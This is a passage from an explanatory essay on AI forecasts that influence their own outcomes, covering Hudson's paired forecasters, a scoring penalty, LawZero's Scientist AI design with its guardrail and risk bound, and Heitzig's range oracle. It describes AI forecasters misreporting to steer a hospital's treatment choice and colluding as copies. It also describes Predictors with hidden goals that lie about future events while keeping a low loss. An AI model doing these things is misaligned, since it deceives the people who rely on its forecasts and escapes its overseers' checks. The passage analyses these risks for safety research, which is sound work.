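Hudson's proofs assume that both AIs know the true probabilities. If one knows more than the other, the incentive that traders have in decision markets reappears. Suppose the first AI knows that the true probabilities are 70% for treatment A and 5% for treatment B, while the second has read misleading publicity for B and forecasts 55% for A and 60% for B.

| First AI's report | Treatment chosen | First AI's expected gain |
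|---|---|---|
| Honest: 70% for A, 5% for B | A | 0.02 |
| 0% for A, 5% for B | B | 0.30 |

The first AI hides what it knows about A, which leads the hospital to choose the treatment that the other AI is most wrong about. The hospital would make the same choice if it averaged the two forecasts. Private information made no difference in Hudson's simulations, but Hudson writes in a project report on the funding site Manifund that a general solution is unlikely to exist without unrealistic assumptions.

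That report's practical solution is to use two dropout versions of one model, which have the same information, but this doesn't protect against gaps in what both versions know. If the publicity had misled both versions equally, both would honestly recommend B, and the competition would give neither a reason to correct the other.

Using copies also makes collusion more likely. The two scores always add up to zero, so an agreement can't raise both, but it doesn't have to lower either. If both AIs wanted the hospital to use treatment B, they could both report 0% for A and still score zero. Either could then gain 0.49 by breaking the agreement. Training would reward a model for doing so, but only if the model sometimes tried an honest report.

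Copies may lose the incentive to forecast truthfully even without an agreement. If each assumes that the other will report whatever it reports, each expects a score of zero for any forecast. For counterfactual oracles, the same assumption restored the incentive to manipulate, whereas here it could let any other preference decide the forecast. A developer who uses copies to equalise information therefore depends more heavily on each copy treating the other's report as fixed.

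### When there is no single decision-maker

Thousands of drivers decide whether to fill their tanks, so a government can't easily ask for one petrol forecast per decision. Competition can still help if the government publishes one AI's forecast and keeps a second AI's forecast secret until the outcome is known. The second AI sees the published forecast p before making its own, so it does best by reporting f(p), the true chance of a shortage after the announcement. The first AI's expected penalty is then (p − f(p))².

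The first AI now loses 0.013 by announcing 12.5%, the best report under the ordinary Brier score, and loses nothing by announcing the self-fulfilling 28.6%. In the bank example, though, it would lose nothing by announcing 10%, 60% or 90%. It would no longer favour the forecasts that make the outcome more predictable, but it would have no incentive to choose the one that saves the bank.

Boeken and colleagues reach the same penalty without a second forecaster, by estimating the uncertainty from repeated outcomes. Suppose the forecast p applies to n similar cases and the event happens in a fraction r of them. The penalty is

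(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The first term averages (p − q)² + q(1 − q)/n, where q is the true probability after the forecast. The second averages q(1 − q)/n, so subtracting it leaves an average penalty of (p − q)². If ten similar regions each receive a forecast of 12.5% and three have shortages, the penalty is 0.031 − 0.023, or about 0.007. A single penalty may be far from the average or even negative, but the incentive is right with as few as two cases.

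In the hospital, this penalty removes the AI's reason to lie about treatment A without giving it a reason to tell the truth. Reporting 0% for A and 5% for B has an expected penalty of zero, as honesty does, because the hospital sees only B's results. Giving every treatment some chance of being chosen makes honesty strictly better. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this wouldn't require the hospital to know the exact probabilities, but some patients would still have to receive B. The penalty also requires at least two comparable outcomes for each option, while Hudson's paired forecasters need only one. A hospital can collect multiple outcomes, but a government deciding whether to go to war can't.

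## Training without feedback from consequences: LawZero's Scientist AI

Hudson's paired forecasters still earn scores for forecasts that people have read, so the designer has to make sure that they gain nothing by influencing the outcome. The AI safety organisation LawZero wants to keep such scores out of training. Its proposed design, Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of such scores with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also has to predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly.

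Bengio and colleagues describe three stages. The developer rewrites the training text to distinguish claims from facts, trains the Predictor on the result, and adds a separate layer of ordinary code that controls which answers are released.

### Keeping claims apart from facts

A model trained to continue human text learns what people write, including flattery and scheming. For most text, Scientist AI's dataset would instead record that a named source made a claim at a certain time and place, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation. Only direct measurements, the output of executed programs and proven statements would enter the dataset as facts. In one of their examples, a Flat Earth Society page claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The dataset records that the society published this claim in 2025 and leaves the Predictor to estimate whether it is true.

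The Predictor treats "X is true" as a hidden variable that may help to explain why someone said X. Suppose the chance of a petrol shortage is 20%. A trade association warns of a shortage in 90% of the cases where one is coming, but also in 60% of the cases where none is. Its warning raises the probability only to

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%.

If the warning came from an engineer who gives one in 80% and 10% of those cases, respectively, the probability would rise to 67%. Ten newspaper articles that reprint the association's press release add almost no evidence, because they all have the same source. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. The model would learn more from each copy about the people who make the claim, but would not necessarily change its estimate of the Earth's shape.

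The network is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that results from starting with a broad prior over causal explanations of the world and updating it on the whole dataset by Bayes' rule. The training loss must be zero only if every answer matches the posterior. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so the network approximates it. For harder questions, a second learned component, the Explainer, proposes relevant statements such as "a refinery will close in May". The Predictor then assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system averages over several sets of them.

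Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualisation but do not yet offer a finished algorithm for it. They also point out that, outside mathematics and science, nearly every record in the training data would be a claim. The Predictor would rarely see an everyday statement confirmed as fact, so it might learn to read "X is true" as "well-informed people say X". Forecasting has this problem too, since the outcomes used to train *Future-as-Label*'s model came from news articles. Bengio and colleagues reply that one fact can be a simpler explanation for many people's claims than a separate reason for each speaker, so training should favour the factual reading. They treat this as an assumption that still needs experimental testing.

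### What the training rule forbids

Training is consequence-invariant if nothing in it rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of what follows from releasing its answers. This rule covers the loss, the method for updating the network, and the choice among checkpoints (saved versions of the network). It applies to predicted and desired consequences as well as real ones, so a developer can't reward answers for leading to good outcomes in a simulation. Training the Predictor to prevent disasters would also break the rule, because it would teach the Predictor to favour some outcomes over others.

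The ban on choosing checkpoints by their error after deployment prevents a selection step that can reward influence on outcomes, even if every earlier training step used only past data. In the petrol example, a checkpoint that announces 12.5% would get a better live Brier score than one that announces the self-fulfilling 28.6%. Under the rule, developers compare checkpoints on the fixed dataset rather than on their live scores.

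Training on past events, as *Future-as-Label* does, already appears to satisfy the rule, unlike training on human ratings, which rewards answers for their effect on readers. Much of what Scientist AI adds to existing forecasters is therefore its training data and its starting point, a randomly initialized network instead of a language model that has learned to imitate people.

The rule allows the Predictor to learn what its forecasts would cause. A user can ask how likely a petrol shortage is if the published forecast is 12.5%, and an accurate Predictor would answer 23.75%. It has to treat the 12.5% as a number someone set, not as evidence. Otherwise it might infer from the low forecast that the forecaster had seen reassuring data. Each such question has a single right answer, so the Predictor itself never has to pick a self-fulfilling forecast.

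It may be hard to train a model to answer these questions well, because outcomes are observed only for the forecast that was published. If a government has always announced about 20%, the data contain little evidence of how drivers would react to 70%. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset.

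They also state the rule mathematically. Some relabellings of possible futures, such as swapping heads and tails in future coin tosses, leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if applying any such relabelling only relabels the result of each update.

In their example, a counter moves up or down by one at each step. If the published chance of an upward move is from 25% to 75%, it becomes the real chance, so the forecast is accurate. A Predictor could therefore drive the counter to +5 by forecasting 75% whenever the counter is lower and 25% whenever it is higher. But swapping up and down turns this pattern into one that drives the counter to −5, and a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat the two directions alike. If it forecasts 75% at −3, it must forecast 25% at +3, so it can't push the counter towards +5 from both positions.

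It can still push the counter towards 0, because that pattern is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on the target having an equally likely counterpart. A bank's survival and its collapse aren't obviously mirror images, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how far the symmetry protects against steering in such cases. They also do not settle how the mathematical condition relates to the plain rule, although they argue that rewarding a Predictor for causing preferred outcomes would violate both.

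### Deciding what to release

The layer around the Predictor, called the Scaffold, may take consequences into account, but only by explicit criteria that people can audit. Its main safeguard is a guardrail. For each answer q, the Scaffold asks the Predictor for the probability of a harmful event H if it releases q and if it releases nothing. It withholds the answer if

log-odds(H if q is released) − log-odds(H if nothing is released)

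reaches a set threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor thinks that they would work with probability 55%, and that telling the user so has a 30% chance of causing harm. If the chance of harm were 1% without an answer, the log-odds would rise by 3.7, and the Scaffold would return an abstention symbol.

The same safeguard could block a useful forecast. If designers list petrol shortages as a harm, publishing the accurate forecast of 28.6% raises the chance of a shortage from 20% to 28.6%, an increase of 0.47 in log-odds. With a threshold of 0.4, the Scaffold would withhold the forecast, and drivers who knew the rule might take its absence as a warning.

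Small effects can also add up. Suppose a harmful event has a 0.01% chance, and each of 1,000 answers raises its log-odds by 0.01. Every answer would pass a threshold of 0.05, but if the effects accumulate, the final chance is 69%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the risk from the whole deployment, but they leave open how to choose the threshold for single answers so that the total risk stays within that limit.

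### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Even with a neutral training target, training might accidentally produce a Predictor that does great harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H above the limit for the whole deployment, compared with releasing nothing. They measure this risk with the posterior's probabilities, so the guarantee doesn't cover hazards that the data give no reason to expect. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse by people.

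The argument groups all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band among randomly initialised networks. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then

probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof is short. Training multiplies the dangerous share of any band by at most C, so that share is at most C × R after training. The overall probability is an average over the bands, weighted by how likely training is to end up in each, so it is also at most C × R. If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a thousand. The bound holds at every training step, so it also covers a Predictor that a developer takes out of training early.

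If C is a million instead, the bound is 100% and gives no reassurance. With a finite number of bands, some finite C always exists, because no share can exceed 100%. The safety case therefore depends on how large C and R are, and nobody has measured either.

The case for a small R is that large harms need many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 conversation turns with each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

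The figure is meant as an illustration, and its assumption that errors are independent is optimistic. A neural network uses the same weights for every conversation, so one fault can produce all the errors at once. If 1% of Predictors generally underestimated the harm gradual influence does to people, close to 1% of Predictors could be dangerous.

Instead of assuming independence, the appendix makes a geometric argument. It treats each Predictor's deviation from the posterior as a direction in a high-dimensional space. If the space has 10,000 dimensions and 100 of them matter for the harm, those 100 account for about 1% of the squared deviation in a randomly chosen direction. If a Predictor is dangerous only when they account for at least 5%, the appendix's formula puts the share of dangerous Predictors below 10^−89. But this assumes that all directions are equally likely. If networks' errors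 tend to fall in the dimensions that matter for the harm, 5% could be typical, and the bound would no longer hold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

R is also hard to estimate for the Predictors that developers would use. At low loss, it describes random networks that happen to forecast well, which are too rare ever to be drawn by chance. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics to search for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

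They argue that C should be small because a consequence-invariant process receives no signal about which Predictors are dangerous. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident if they shared some feature it responds to, such as the size of their gradients. This argument seems stronger than the one about R, since it at least excludes direct reward for steering, but it gives no numerical estimate of C.

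### What has been shown

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Relabelling equally likely futures leaves the exact posterior unchanged | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R | Proved |
| R is small | Argued, but not established for any particular harm |
| C is small | Assumed, with reasons |
| The trained Predictor comes close to the posterior on users' questions | Assumed |
| The posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |
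| Software can sort text reliably into facts and claims | Required, with no algorithm yet |

The accuracy results depend heavily on the fifth row. For instance, Bengio and colleagues prove that confident answers the posterior doesn't support become rare as training continues, but they assume in the proof that the Predictor converges to the posterior.

In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that LawZero was building the system in steps and testing each component at increasing scales. The later paper by Bengio and colleagues reports no trained Predictor or experiments. It proposes some tests, such as checking whether the Predictor still distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X" after the statements are paraphrased or translated.

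### Hidden goals, later data and cost

Bengio and colleagues argue that the bound applies whatever causes the errors, so it also covers an inner optimiser, meaning a network that has developed a goal of its own even though training never rewarded one. To do harm, such a network would have to give many false but coordinated answers about risk, which would raise its loss, or reveal its goal in the explanations that the system averages over. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long plans harder to carry out.

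The strength of the reply depends on the coverage of the training questions. The design requires a fixed minimum share of them to be about harm. But a network that answered those honestly and lied only about events after its training data ended might still have a low measured loss if the developer had no good check on its answers about the future. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the network could hold beliefs that never appear in the written explanations.

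Another objection is that the rule fixes the dataset for only one training run. Developers may add the results of deployed forecasts to the dataset for the next run, so the Predictor's own effects become training data. Bengio and colleagues answer that the current run does not reward influencing future data, and that later runs treat those results as ordinary evidence. Retraining could even help with the petrol forecasts, because a later Predictor needs a record that shortages followed 26% of the time after a published forecast of 20% to learn how drivers react.

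If LawZero built two versions and kept developing the one with the better live record, it would be selecting for influence across runs. The definition by Bengio and colleagues excludes this as well, but it doesn't bind customers who switch to the forecaster with the best record. Fitting a calibrator to published forecasts would raise a similar problem, which developers could avoid by measuring errors only on past events or on forecasts that nobody read.

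It is uncertain how many resources Scientist AI would require. Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor does not start from a pre-trained language model, so a developer would have to contextualise an enormous body of text and train on it from scratch. They argue that the rewritten text loses no information and that the same architectures and computing power should be enough, but they call this an engineering requirement that nobody has verified. Averaging over the Explainer's proposals would also increase the computation needed for each answer. As a less demanding first step, they suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualised data, which could provide evidence about the approach without meeting its full requirements.

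A Predictor that never acts might also be less competitive than systems that run experiments and use tools. Bengio and colleagues assign those activities to the Scaffold, which can search databases or run simulations and pass the results to the Predictor. They don't estimate when a competitive version could be ready. A single developer spent about $2,000 on the bot that won a Metaculus Cup, which is less than it would cost to train a large model from scratch. People could therefore already rely on other forecasters by the time the design is ready. Its guarantee also covers only one Predictor working alone.

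### Choosing among forecasts that would each come true

The Predictor can estimate what would follow each possible announcement, but the Scaffold still has to choose one to publish. It looks for one that would be self-fulfilling according to the Predictor's estimates. In the petrol example only 28.6% meets this condition, while in the bank example 10%, 60% and 90% all do.

When no forecast passes, Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to publish the one with the smallest gap between forecast and result. This can go badly wrong, as in the intensive care example, where that forecast is 70%, just too low to trigger the extra care that would save most of the patients. The guardrail might not block it. If patients without a forecast don't get the extra care either, their risk is 90% in both cases, so releasing the forecast adds no harm.

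When several forecasts pass, the Scaffold may use any audited criterion from a list that includes performance on past data, the size of the remaining gap and the predicted risk of harm. Of these, only the risk of harm can separate the three forecasts in the bank example, because all three have a gap of zero and past performance measures the Predictor as a whole, not individual answers. If the designers have listed bank runs as a harm, the Scaffold announces 10%.

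Fornasiere and colleagues mention a different rule, which picks the forecast that "commits the least about the future". If this means the most uncertain forecast, the Scaffold would announce 60%, and the bank would then have a 60% chance of a run. Both rules come from the same organisation and can be inspected, but they lead to very different results for depositors.

People may also disagree about what counts as harm. In Heitzig's example of the start-up founder, forecasts of a 10%, 80% or 90% chance of success would each be accurate once announced. Suppose investors would put in $10 million after a 90% forecast and $500,000 after a 10% forecast. A Scaffold designed to prevent business failures would announce 90%. One designed to minimise investors' expected losses would announce 10%, because those losses would be $450,000 instead of $1 million. An auditor could confirm that the Scaffold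 followed its rule, but the choice of rule would still have determined the company's chance of success.

### Heitzig's range fixed by rule

Heitzig wants to remove this choice. His oracle reports a set of probabilities, and a rule written in advance determines which set. The rule must do more than require the outcome's probability to fall inside the announced set. A set containing only 10% and a set containing only 90% would both meet that requirement, so something would still have to choose between them. The uninformative range from 0% to 100% would meet it too.

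He therefore imposes a stricter condition. Readers may narrow the announced set in any way they like and act on the smaller set. The original set must contain every probability that could result from this, and nothing else. It must also contain the baseline, which is the probability if the oracle gives no answer. In symbols, if f(C′) is the event's probability after readers act on the set C′, the answer C must satisfy

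C = {f(C′) : C′ is part of C, including the empty set}.

The oracle reports the smallest such set, which exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem on order-preserving functions. If forecasts don't affect the event, this set contains only the ordinary forecast.

The answer is easiest to calculate if the oracle may report only unbroken ranges. Heitzig also assumes that a higher single forecast never leads to a lower chance, and that announcing a range never leads to an outcome outside those that announcing its values individually would produce. The range then runs from the baseline to the value that repeated forecasting would reach from there. In his version of the start-up example, the baseline is 40%. Announcing 40% discourages investors and lowers the chance to 31%, announcing 31% lowers it to 23%, and the sequence continues through 17% and 14% towards 10%. The oracle therefore reports a range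 of 10% to 40%.

This answer leaves out 80% and 90%, although either forecast would come true if announced. Heitzig argues that leaving them out is justified because readers who start from the baseline would never reach those values. He also offers an even-handed variant, the smallest self-consistent answer that includes the baseline and every self-fulfilling forecast. For the start-up, this is 10% to 90%. He leaves open which version is better.

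The conditions don't always hold. His own example, in which a wide range unsettles people and pulls the outcome back towards 40%, breaks the second one. The smallest unbroken range in this example is still 10% to 40%, but if gaps are allowed, the smallest set is everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%.

| Announcement | How it was chosen | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
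| None | – | 40% |
| 40% | Forecast for the case where nobody reads it | 31% |
| 10% to 40% | Smallest self-consistent range | 22% |
| 10% to 90% | Even-handed variant | 41% |
| 10%, 80% or 90% | Audited choice by the Scaffold | 10%, 80% or 90% |

The last column is calculated from a reaction function that Heitzig made up for the example. The smallest range takes the choice away from the oracle but nearly halves the founder's chance of success. The even-handed range hardly changes that chance.

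The rule can also be very sensitive to the baseline. In the bank example, a baseline of 59% gives a range of 10% to 59%, while a baseline of 61% gives 61% to 90%. With the first range, a Scaffold told to avoid bank runs could still announce 10%, but an answer from the second would alarm depositors. A Predictor with a hidden preference could switch between the two ranges by shifting its estimate of the baseline by two points. A fixed rule for the last step therefore doesn't replace honest training. Heitzig presents his proposal as a complement to Scientist AI, with the Predictor estimating the reactions and the rule selecting the answer.

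### What a wide answer is worth

A range helps users who would make the same decision at every probability in it. Given a forecast of 10% to 40%, a bank that lends only to companies with at least a 70% chance of success can turn the founder down, but an investor who breaks even at 25% can't decide. If users' break-even points were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, 70% of users could decide from a range of 10% to 40%, but only 20% could decide from a range of 10% to 90%.

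Part of the range is useless to anyone who has read the answer. Under the no-overshoot condition, the chance of success after the oracle announces 10% to 40% can't be higher than 31%, which is the chance when people react to a forecast of 40%. The chance is 40% only if the oracle gives no answer. Heitzig's own objection to counterfactual oracles therefore applies to the upper end of his range.

The system also has a more precise estimate than the range it publishes. To apply the rule, it must predict what happens after each possible announcement, so it can calculate that the chance after announcing this range is 22%. Publishing that number would change the outcome again, but an evaluator needs it, because proper scoring rules don't work well for sets, and an oracle that always answered 0% to 100% would never be wrong. Heitzig therefore suggests scoring the Predictor on its single probability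 for the announcement actually made, while showing users only the range.

For most questions the loss would be small. The range for the petrol shortage ran from 20% to 28.6%, but if each extra point in the forecast moved the chance by only 0.02 points, it would run from 20% to 20.4%. Users can also judge from the width of the range roughly how much the forecast itself affects the outcome, which they couldn't do from a single number.

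When a forecast strongly influences the outcome, a separate forecast for each possible decision often serves users better. For the intensive care patients, the smallest range would be 20% to 90%, assuming again that people react to a range only as they would to some number within it. This range includes the risk with extra care and the risk without it, but doctors can't tell from it which is which.
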